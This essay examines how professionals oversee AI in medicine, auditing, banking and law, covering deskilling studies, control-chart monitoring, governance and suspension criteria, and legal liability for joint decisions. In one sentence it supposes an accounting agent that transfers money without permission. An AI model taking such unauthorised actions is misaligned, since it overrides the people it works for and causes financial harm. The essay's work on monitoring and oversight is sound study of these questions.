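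The doctor can *explain* the first decision if she knows that the patient has needed no extra oxygen since yesterday and is eating normally. She can *endorse* it if she has seen that evidence for herself and it convinces her. Then the patient's daughter *challenges* the plan because her mother can't climb the stairs. The AI's low-risk rating doesn't address this if the AI had no information about the stairs. The doctor must either know that a physiotherapist has tried the patient on stairs or keep her in until one has. The doctor gives a reason for every change to the medicines, and so notices that the draft still lists a blood pressure tablet that the team stopped when the patient's kidney function fell. Someone must also be able to *correct* the decision. A test result may arrive after the patient has gone home and the doctor has finished her shift, so the record should include who will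 receive it and who can call the patient back.

The challenge is probably the most revealing part. A doctor who hasn't weighed the AI's reasons can still repeat them, but that won't answer a question the AI never considered. Ye's position paper reports no trial of checkpoints, so the case for them rests on argument. Checkpoints also take time, and if a hospital put one on every line of a discharge letter, doctors would soon click through them without thinking.

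### A protocol for accounting judgements

The accounting paper turns similar ideas into a sequence of steps that software can enforce. These steps could apply, for example, when an auditor must decide whether a bank has set aside enough money for loans that may go bad.

1. The auditor records her own estimate, the evidence for it and her confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The software hides the AI's output until she has done this.
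2. The software shows the AI's conclusion and its reasons claim by claim, each with its place in the file. It also lists missing information, unresolved assumptions and anything that would change the recommendation. It shows no percentage for the AI's confidence unless someone has tested such percentages against known answers.
3. The auditor opens the sources and answers three questions. How far does she agree? What evidence did she use that the AI did not, or the reverse? Where does her reasoning differ from the AI's? She logs an exception for each claim that is contested or lacks support. In some versions, she can also challenge the AI and keep its reply on file.
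4. She writes and signs her conclusion. Every exception needs an outcome: she has dealt with it, she accepts it for a stated reason, or she withholds the decision.

An invented record in the paper illustrates the last of these outcomes. A bank has lent 1,000,000, estimates a 3 percent probability of default, and expects to lose 40 percent of the money if a default occurs. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 12,000. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has established whether the loans are in the right risk category, whether the calculation needs discounting, or whether its economic forecasts are adequate. The record therefore includes 12,000 as a calculation but no conclusion about how much the bank should set aside, a distinction that a simple "approve" button would not allow.

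So far, the researchers have mostly tested the software. Their programs gave the intended verdict on 26 sequences of steps and 33 finished records, most of them deliberately faulty. They also built a record that passed a stricter version of the checks even though its source supplied a different figure from the one its text required.

In a separate test, the researchers searched 1,406 pages of three banks' annual reports for the sources of 18 figures. An ordinary search put the right page first for 13 of them, and requiring the number, year and unit to appear together on the page did not improve this. One miss involved a £36 million allowance on a class of Barclays mortgages, where the top result was a page on which £36 million was the total of a different adjustment. An AI could cite that page and appear to have the right number, year and unit, so the auditor has to open the source and read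 the labels in the table.

The paper reports no trial in which accountants use the protocol, so it remains unknown whether it improves anyone's judgement. The paper lists several ways it might backfire. Writing down an early estimate may entrench an auditor's mistake, the checks may come to be done mechanically, and a longer exchange may make a wrong AI more persuasive. The experiment the paper proposes would not show whether recording an estimate first helps, because every participant would do so.

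In the closest medical evidence, a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's output did no better than those who saw it first. The stronger reason for professionals to record their own opinion first is therefore that reviewers can later compare the final decision with an opinion the AI did not influence.

| In the record | What a reviewer can check | What remains open |
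|---|---|---|
| First estimate and its evidence | Whether she committed to a view before seeing the AI's | Whether she gave it much thought |
| The AI's version and output | What advice she received | Whether the advice was sound |
| A source for each claim, down to table, row and column | Whether the source exists and contains the figure | Whether the source is right, or enough |
| Exceptions and their outcomes | Whether she left any unanswered | Whether her reasons are good |
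| Signed conclusion | Who answers for it | Whether she understands it |

A review can therefore be poor even when its record is complete. A few hundred records would be more informative, because comparing them with the right answers, once those are known, would show how often people gave up a correct view for the AI's error or rejected its good advice.

### Does skill fade?

The protocol also assumes that the auditor can still form a view alone. The best-known evidence that this ability may weaken comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

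Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks possible growths on the screen, and a trial's random schedule determined which days it was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

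The doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the software arrived to 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and an association remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. With AI, the rate was 25.3 percent, which is higher than 22.4 percent but no improvement on the rate before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues infer that trials comparing examinations with and without AI may overstate its benefit, because using the software may have made the doctors worse without it.

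But the centres' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could explain the fall. Osmani also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) notes that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can affect how much they find.

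The fall was also very uneven. Among the five women, the rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, and nobody has explained why. Among the 14 men, it fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, which could easily be chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed. The study is therefore a good reason to investigate, but weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose by using AI.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. For the six experienced doctors, the rates in the three periods were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 percent, so there was no clear effect during or after AI use. Three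 of the six did worse at the end than at the start, and three did better.

The two studies may both be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Norwegian measure also excluded the smallest polyps, which the Polish one counted. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. But if a hospital keeps its AI and the system fails one morning, its doctors will be in the position of the Polish group, without months to readjust.

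Budzyń and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from other settings, including an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. In a later exchange of letters, they point to aviation, where heavy use of automation has weakened pilots' manual flying skills. They describe their own study as meant to generate hypotheses.

In the same exchange, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* that losing a skill need not be harmful. A doctor whose software reliably spots growths can spend more attention on exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what a growth is. They call this *skill reallocation*, and consider it unsafe only if nobody preserves the abilities needed when the AI is unavailable, degraded or misleading. This seems right in principle, since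 being slow at long division does most people little harm. In the Polish centres, though, the attention that AI freed did not visibly improve detection, even when the software was on.

### Learning without the routine cases

Trainees have no earlier skill to fall back on. They learn largely from routine cases, which an organisation is likely to give to AI first. In the hypothetical service in which AI decided 7,000 of 10,000 cases alone, a trainee would see only the 3,000 hard ones. She would need more than three times as long to see the same number of cases, and few of them would teach her what an ordinary one looks like. Similarly, a junior auditor who only reviews AI-drafted memoranda gets little practice in deciding what a memorandum should contain, although a few years later she will be supervising both juniors and AI.

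The seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when it began. Using AI raised the share of examinations in which they found a larger polyp from 31.9 to 39.5 percent. After they stopped using it, the share was 36.3 percent, but once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between the doctors, there was almost no change from the start. There was no clear sign that the software had taught them anything or held them back, although three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to show much.

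In another letter, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees will look for the AI's marks instead of polyps. They cite a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was on. A trainee who learned to look that way could miss whatever the software failed to mark, and might never learn to search systematically, as good endoscopists do.

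### Remedies and what they cost

Forming a view first is the remedy that takes the most time if professionals do it for every case, because they complete the task before the AI contributes anything. If an unaided view takes ten minutes and a professional decides 20 cases a day, doing this for every case takes 200 minutes a day. Doing it for two cases chosen at random takes 20 minutes, and over 200 working days it yields 400 independent opinions to compare with the AI's. The accounting protocol draws on 2021 experiments by Buçinca and colleagues on ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. These can reduce overreliance, but the accounting paper doesn't assume the effect carries over to professionals. A sensible compromise is to require a first view at ownership checkpoints and in a random sample of other cases.

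Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periodic work without AI, either in routine practice or in simulation. Levartovsky and Kopylov propose such sessions for trainees, along with structured tests of competence. The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that switching the AI off is enough. After the software arrived, the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it, so if their skill really fell, it fell despite plenty of unaided work. Unaided practice may need feedback to be useful.

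Working without AI can also leave patients worse off. Judging by the Norwegian figures, about eight more in every 100 patients would have a larger polyp found if a trainee used AI. With a scan or a document, the trainee can avoid this problem by deciding unaided and then having the AI check the case before the decision takes effect. The patient keeps the benefit of the AI, and the trainee learns at once what she missed. The extra time is the difference between an unaided reading and an assisted one.

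Someone also needs to notice if skill declines. Van de Sande and colleagues propose auditing performance with and without AI as separate indicators. Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford already monitors each doctor's detection rates and works with those whose rates are low. But one doctor's figures are too noisy to reveal a fall as large as the one in the Polish study. By a standard calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting that fall, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, requires about 820 examinations before and 820 after. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the first period. To detect such a fall within months, a department must pool its doctors' results and may also need to combine them with other departments'.

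*Planted errors* exercise a different skill, catching an AI's mistakes. A reviewer who handles 1,000 cases a year with an AI that is wrong in 1 percent of them sees only ten errors. If her department adds 40 old cases with known errors, she gets five times as much practice, and the department can measure her catch rate more precisely. If she catches two-thirds of the errors, the margin of error is about 29 percentage points with ten cases and 13 with 50. At three minutes each, the extra reviews take two hours a year. The department must tell staff that it plants errors and make sure the planted cases can't affect real patients or clients. It should also count how many correct outputs reviewers reject, because people who expect planted errors may start to see errors where there are none.

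*Protected training cases* are routine cases that an organisation keeps for trainees even though the AI could handle them. In the service with 7,000 routine cases, delegation saved 350 hours of review. Reserving 500 of those cases for trainees, at ten minutes for the trainee and five for a supervisor who discusses the result, would use 125 hours, or a little over a third of the saving. The organisation can set aside this time if it plans to when it first delegates the work. Finding the time is much harder later, when managers have already put the saved hours to other uses and the people who could have supervised have left.

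## Monitoring a system in use and stopping it

A department that pools its doctors' results to check for fading skill can also use them to check whether the joint system is getting worse. Ordinary software usually fails in an obvious way, but AI systems tend to degrade slowly, according to an AMA article on guardrails for health systems. Someone has to count errors across many cases to detect this, because a single wrong answer looks the same whether the system is wrong in 2 percent of cases or in 4 percent.

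### How many cases it takes

The usual instrument is a *control chart*, which comes from factory quality control. It plots the error rate each month against a limit that the normal rate should almost never cross by chance. If *p* is the normal error rate and *n* the number of cases audited, the limit is

*p* + 3 × √(*p*(1 - *p*)/*n*)

The square root is the standard deviation, the typical amount by which chance alone moves the monthly rate. It shrinks as *n* grows, so a larger audit can have a tighter limit.

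In an invented example, the normal error rate of 2 percent doubles. One professional audits 100 of her cases each month. Her alarm limit is 6.2 percent, so seven errors trigger the alarm, but she would expect only four at the doubled rate. A group of five colleagues pools 500 cases. Their limit is 3.9 percent, so 20 errors trigger the alarm, which is the number they would expect at the doubled rate.

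| | One professional | Group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Cases audited per month | 100 | 500 |
| Errors that trigger the alarm | 7 | 20 |
| Chance of an alarm in a normal month | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Chance of an alarm after the rate doubles | 11% | 53% |
| Average wait for an alarm after it doubles | 9 months | 2 months |

The professional's alarm goes off about one month in nine, and the group's about every second month. She has a one in four chance of going a whole year without an alarm. Lowering her limit from three standard deviations to two would catch the doubling in 37 percent of months, but it would also set off a false alarm about every 20 months.

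If the five colleagues kept separate charts, at least one chart would raise an alarm in about 43 percent of months, which is not much worse than pooling. But false alarms would occur about every four years instead of about every 25, and a real alarm on one chart would look like one person's bad month. Much of the benefit of pooling comes from having someone look at everyone's results together.

The example also makes monitoring look easier than it is, because it assumes that the auditors know within a month which decisions were wrong. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) lists missing or delayed information of this kind among the main obstacles to monitoring. A missed breast cancer may take two years to appear. A lawyer may learn that a contract clause was defective only when the parties have a dispute, which may never happen. Treatment can also hide whether an alert was correct.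 If a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics that prevent sepsis, the alert may look like a false one.

Delegation removes another way to find errors. When a radiologist reads the same X-rays as an AI, their disagreements show where to look for mistakes. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this comparison is lost once the AI reports normal X-rays alone, and suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection. Re-reading takes up some of the time that delegation saved, but without it a hospital would mostly learn of missed findings from patients who came back ill.

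Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review in which only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after release. They argue that monitoring tests should have rates of false alarms and missed changes set in advance, and should need few cases with known answers. A control chart meets the first requirement but not the second.

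Language models are harder to monitor because one model may do dozens of tasks, each with too few cases to chart. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring the capabilities that these tasks share instead of each task separately. A hospital that uses one model to summarise both referrals and discharge notes could then count the errors in both together. According to the paper, nobody has yet settled how often to test or what threshold should trigger an alarm.

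### A failure that monitoring caught, and one it missed

At the University of Michigan, nurses could report that there were too many Epic sepsis alerts, but the hospital's AI governing committee had the authority to switch them off.

A chart could have shown the same change before anyone knew which patients had sepsis. If 9 percent of a hospital's 500 patients normally trigger an alert on a given day, the three-standard-deviation limit is about 13 percent. The rise to 21 percent that Wong and colleagues found would exceed that limit on the first day. The committee would then know to investigate, though the chart would not show the cause.

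The other failure took longer to discover, and hundreds of hospitals had installed the model by the time an independent test found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that only 12 percent of the model's alerts were correct, and *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* reports that it performed substantially worse than the developer had claimed.

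A control chart would probably not have helped those hospitals, because it compares a system with its own past performance. If a model performs badly from its first day, that performance becomes the baseline, and the model never crosses the chart's limit. Monitoring therefore has to start with a test of whether the system is good enough.

### The steps of a governance programme

A monitoring programme starts with an *inventory*, because an organisation can't monitor a system it doesn't know it has. Suppliers now add AI features to software organisations already own, so a list of purchases isn't enough. Each entry should include what the system is for, what it is allowed to do, which version is running and who is responsible for it.

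The next step is *local validation*, in which the organisation runs the system on its own recent cases, or on current ones with the output hidden, before anyone acts on the system's output. The results show whether the error rate is acceptable and provide the normal error rate for the control chart. Ideally, the test also includes the staff who will use the system.

Each system also needs a named owner. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes questions for an organisation's leaders, among them who is monitoring the system and what would cause them to shut it down. These are good questions for the owner too. If she can't say what would cause her to shut the system down, or would need the supplier's permission to do so, the organisation has named her as owner without giving her control of the system.

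Once the system is running, its owner needs to measure how people and the AI perform together. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) suggests tracking the AI's error rates along with near misses, disagreements between clinicians and the AI, clusters of cases where clinicians override it, and the time people spend on its output. Senior clinicians and safety staff then have to distinguish real decline from chance variation.

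Monitoring the AI's error rate is not enough, because reviewers may start to catch fewer of its errors. Suppose an AI is wrong in 30 of every 1,000 cases and reviewers catch 20 of those errors, so 10 reach patients. A year later the reviewers are busier or more trusting and catch only 10. Twice as many errors now reach patients, although the AI's error rate hasn't changed. Tracking the time reviewers spend on each case might reveal the problem, and planting known errors would directly measure how many they catch.

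*Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* reasonably treats frequent overrides as a warning sign, but a falling override rate can also be a warning. The rate may fall because the AI has improved or because people have stopped checking its output, and only a sample of cases with known answers can distinguish the two.

Monitoring should also cover how quickly people respond to alerts. In a study of more than 590,000 patient encounters with another sepsis alert, TREWS, deaths in hospital were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Clinicians may have responded faster to patients they could more easily help, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the alert. Even so, a hospital that tracked only the accuracy of TREWS would miss changes in response time, which may matter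 as much.

*Incident reports* pick up problems that nobody thought to measure, such as the AI attaching a correct result to the wrong patient. They are a poor guide to how often problems happen, because people report only a small share of what goes wrong with medical devices. They are more useful when organisations share them. If an error happens once a year in each of 50 hospitals, each hospital can mistake it for bad luck unless it sees the others' reports. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

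A system needs *re-approval* after any material change, including changes outside the AI model. *High Time for Pathology AI* lists changes to the scanner, the staining of samples, the workflow and the software. Each requires an assessment of its effects and, where warranted, a new validation before the system goes back into use. Someone must approve the update, and the department needs a way to return to the previous version. After an update, the control chart's old normal rate may also no longer apply.

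Managers should set the *criteria for suspension* before any alarm occurs, because by then they will already depend on the time the system saves. The pathology paper recommends two thresholds, one that triggers an investigation and one that stops the system. In the invented group of five, one month with 20 errors might trigger an investigation, and a second such month in a row might stop the system unless the investigation had found a harmless cause.

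Some failures should stop a system after a single case. If an accounting agent transfers money without permission, its controls don't work, and it should be stopped whatever its average error rate. A hospital or firm also needs to decide how the work will continue during a suspension, since the people who once did it may have left.

The last step is withdrawal. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends a plan for safely removing a system that fails, consistently underperforms or loses its technical support, for example because the supplier has gone out of business. For systems that learn as they run and that nobody can monitor, the paper suggests "sunset" clauses, under which permission to use the system expires unless it passes a new validation. Withdrawal then no longer depends on someone showing that the system has declined, which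 can take months even with 500 audited cases a month.

### What hospitals have, and what they can afford

Guidance for US hospitals covers most of these steps. The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued it on 17 September 2025 as the first instalment of their joint work (CHAI, 2025). *New guidance on responsible use of AI* summarises its seven elements: governance structures, patient privacy and transparency, data security, continuous quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and training. Under the guidance, hospitals should test systems on their own patients, monitor the systems closest to patient care most often, obtain validation data from suppliers, and report AI activities and adverse events to their governing boards.

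The guidance is voluntary. When the summary appeared in December 2025, the Joint Commission had not made the guidance part of accreditation, which hospitals' payments from insurers depend on. It could still matter in court, because judges may look to respected guidance when deciding what reasonable care requires.

The three legal scholars who wrote the summary doubt that many hospitals can comply. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and a small hospital is more likely to buy a finished product and trust the supplier's assurances. Among hospitals that use AI, 61 percent had tested its accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had tested it for bias. The scholars also question whether thousands of hospitals should each do this work separately. Hospitals don't assess every doctor's competence from scratch because state licensing bodies have already done part of that,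 but there is no equivalent body for AI.

Surveys support the concern about money. Advisory Board (2025) reports that small hospitals planned to spend a median of 2.3 percent of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance and safety, compared with 6.8 percent at large systems. According to HIT Consultant, only 15 percent of the smallest hospitals were highly confident that they could pass an audit of their AI, and only 34 percent of the largest were. Across all hospitals, 41 percent named suppliers' lack of transparency as a barrier, which more spending by hospitals won't remove.

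Small hospitals also have too few cases, a problem that money alone can't solve. A hospital that produces 100 auditable cases a month is in the same position as the single professional with her own chart, however good its staff and software. Five such hospitals using the same product could pool their cases, which is one reason to share monitoring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study in simulation, proposes a shared monitoring service for radiology, where it finds that monitoring often relies on informal feedback, occasional audits and reports of harm.

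However, pooling makes a problem at a single hospital harder to detect. If the error rate doubled at only one of the five hospitals, the combined rate would rise from 2 to 2.4 percent, and the pooled chart would raise an alarm in only about one month in 50. The affected hospital's own chart would do so one month in nine. Shared monitoring can detect a fault in the product much sooner, but each hospital still has to watch for faults in how the product fits its own patients and staff. The scholars' proposal to do much of the work once would therefore help most with faults in the product itself.

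Censinet's *AI Adoption Survey Reveals Healthcare's Governance Gap And Drive Toward Agentic Usage* (2025) covers 51 US healthcare organisations surveyed by the foundation of CHIME, an association of health IT executives. Of these, 84 percent had an AI governance committee, but only 59 percent had a formal process for approving AI before use. Only five organisations, about 10 percent, had automated monitoring to detect AI in the products they used. About half relied on informal discovery, and the same share on suppliers' release notes. The sample is small, and Censinet has an interest in finding a gap because it sells risk management software.

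A larger survey from the second quarter of 2025 nevertheless had similar results. Of the 233 health systems it covered, 88 percent used AI and 17 percent had a mature governance structure and a full AI strategy, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not* adds that the systems with mature governance tended to be large, and that only half of them said they had enough resources to implement AI tools. The proportion of hospitals with a committee is therefore a poor measure of how many could notice that an error rate had doubled.

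Certification may give hospitals a stronger reason to build the rest. In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certificate for responsible use of AI, and CHAI published governance playbooks to go with it. The certificate covers an organisation's governance and monitoring, not individual AI products (*CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, Healthcare Innovation). The Joint Commission's leaders told Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*, that they had designed it for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. That answers the criticism in principle, but *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the first recipient, in August, was a health system that had been refining its AI governance for years.

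The American College of Radiology will accredit radiology facilities on how they govern, deploy and monitor AI, starting with ten pilot sites in 2027, according to *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities* (Jeffries, 2026). Even well-resourced radiology departments are fairly new to monitoring. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe a Mayo Clinic team that has put 17 of its own algorithms into practice since 2019 but only recently increased its focus on monitoring them. They found few published accounts of practical experience.

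### How banks check their models

Banks have governed statistical models in this way for longer. They use models to estimate things such as how likely a borrower is to default, and a modest error repeated over thousands of loans can be expensive. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing this risk. Its main principle was *effective challenge*, which the Federal Reserve defined as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and bring about changes. Effective challenge depended on the incentives, competence and influence of the people doing the analysis.

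On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge, which means that challengers need the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent need makes that impossible, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

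After that, the bank compares the model's outputs with what happened and keeps checking as products, clients and markets change. It also keeps an inventory of its models. The same principles apply to models it buys, even if the supplier won't reveal the code, because the bank can still compare predictions with results. A hospital that can't get technical documents from its supplier could do the same.

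How much of this a model needs depends on its *materiality*, which combines how much the bank's decisions rely on the model with the model's purpose. A bank may do little more than list and watch an immaterial model, while a material one needs rigorous review. The same approach would let a small hospital put most of its effort into a sepsis alert and very little into software that schedules meetings.

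A hospital, though, has to rank systems by the harm they could do to patients, including small groups of patients, so it shouldn't copy the bank's tiers. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, so materiality mostly reflects what matters to the bank. A model that wrongly refuses small loans to a few hundred people might rank low unless the law gave the bank a reason to rank it higher.

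The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance is expected to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance.

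Examiners have since received separate material on the excluded systems. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state bank supervisors, who oversee about 79 percent of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examining AI in September 2026. In November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a recent executive order does. The framework advises examiners to judge a system by the consequences of failure, not by its technical sophistication. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

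Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that, under the OCC's framework, a bank may document what an agent is allowed to do and what would require human review or suspension, before the agent is used and after material changes. For more consequential agents, the bank may also test its arrangements for suspending the agent and recovering from a failure. These steps are optional, but the framework describes a human "on the loop" as someone who actively monitors a system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. An accountant who has the authority to stop an agent but sees its postings only at the end of the day lacks that practical ability.

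Effective challenge is probably the most useful idea for other professions, although it needs some adapting. Banks can ask staff who did not build a model to test it. Most hospitals and law firms buy their AI, so nobody on the staff built it, but someone chose it, argued for the budget and promised savings. That person has reasons to explain away a bad month, so someone else should read the monitoring chart. Ideally, this would be a practising professional who knows how the system's errors affect patients or clients, working with a statistician who can tell chance variation from a real decline in performance.

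## Who answers when a joint decision goes wrong

Even a well-monitored system will sometimes harm someone, and that person will want to know who answers for it. Philosophers since Aristotle have usually tied responsibility to two conditions. The *knowledge condition* is that a person knew, or should have known, what she was doing and what could result. The *control condition* is that she could have prevented the outcome by choosing differently.

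A joint decision divides knowledge and control among several people, possibly leaving nobody with enough of both to answer for it. For example, a radiologist's software might mark a chest X-ray as normal. She doesn't know why it did so, and she may not know how often it misses tumours in that part of the chest. She can overrule it, but she did not choose the software, its threshold for flagging an image, or the number of X-rays she has to read in a morning. The managers who chose those things never saw the patient, and the engineers who built the software could not have predicted how it would handle this image.

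### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, so the maker answers if it doesn't work as described, and the operator answers if she misuses it. A learning machine changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory, and nobody can easily read what it has learned. Matthias concluded that makers and operators can no longer predict or control such a machine well enough to deserve blame for what it does. Society must then either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap in responsibility.

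The argument for a responsibility gap is strongest for single outputs. Nobody could have predicted that the software would clear a given X-ray, but a hospital can measure how many tumours the software misses per 1,000. A manager who knows that rate and uses the software anyway has foreseen the harm, though not which patient will suffer it. Much of the gap therefore closes if someone has a duty to measure error rates and the power to act on them.

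Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed in 2018 that designers could close the responsibility gap by building systems that meet two conditions. The first, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, *tracing*, requires an outcome to be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

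Suppose a hospital bought the X-ray software to find cancers early, but a manager later raised its threshold to shorten the queue for scans. The system no longer tracks the doctors' reasons for using it. Tracing also fails if the only person who signs the report is a radiologist who has never seen the software's miss rate. A human in the loop is therefore not enough, and someone far from the patient may have more of the control that matters.

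Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, because people often take responsibility for things they did not fully control. Parents apologise and pay when their child breaks a neighbour's window. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and who would seem callous if he felt no worse about it than a bystander. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a senior officer could accept responsibility in advance for what an autonomous weapon does. The head of a hospital could accept responsibility for its software in much the same way.

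These examples are more convincing about accountability than about blame. A parent who pays for a window her child broke puts things right without necessarily having done anything wrong. A hospital chief can owe a patient an explanation and a remedy without deserving blame for one wrong output. But organisations don't always assign responsibility this fairly, and it may fall to whoever is least able to refuse it.

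### Crumple zones and liability sinks

Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" and developed the idea in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system may similarly absorb the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

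One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but the light only indicated whether the valve had received the signal to close. The light and other instruments misled them into cutting back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted.

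The presidential commission that investigated the accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators' actions had turned an incident into a serious accident. It also criticised their training, their procedures, the design of the control room, and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. Operators at another plant with a reactor from the same maker had made a similar mistake 18 months before, without serious harm. Other people therefore had information that could have prevented the error, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island.

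The medical term "liability sink" comes from the heat sink, a part that draws heat away from a machine. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the usual way of using AI in healthcare may reduce the clinician to a "sense check" on the machine while leaving her legally accountable for the decision. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025), in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, interviewed 40 people, 28 of them clinicians, at one National Health Service (NHS) trust in the West Midlands. The clinicians felt ultimately liable for patient outcomes but relied on AI output they found hard to interpret. However, their sense of liability is not evidence of how a court would treat them.

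### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

In England, a professional is not negligent if she follows a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. This is the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that a later case, *Bolitho*, added that the opinion must withstand logical analysis.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has considered how such rules apply to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which covers unintended harm and does not bind courts. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the statement's standard of reasonable care depends on the profession, the task and the situation. A professional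 who doesn't understand a tool well enough, or doesn't oversee its output properly, may be found negligent.

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a GP follows wrong advice from an AI system. A 69-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. The system analyses her blood tests and recommends a higher dose. The GP agrees, and a week later she is in hospital with a bleed that requires surgery. Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, warns that the GP could be wholly liable and argues that the developer should share the liability.

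The case for sharing responsibility is good, but this example is difficult for the GP. An illness of this kind can strengthen warfarin's effect. If staff had entered only the blood tests, the GP had important information that the AI lacked, and could have acted on it. The GP's position would be much stronger if the AI had misread a result in a way that no reasonable doctor would have noticed. A court might then find that relying on the tool was reasonable, in which case the claim against the GP would fail.

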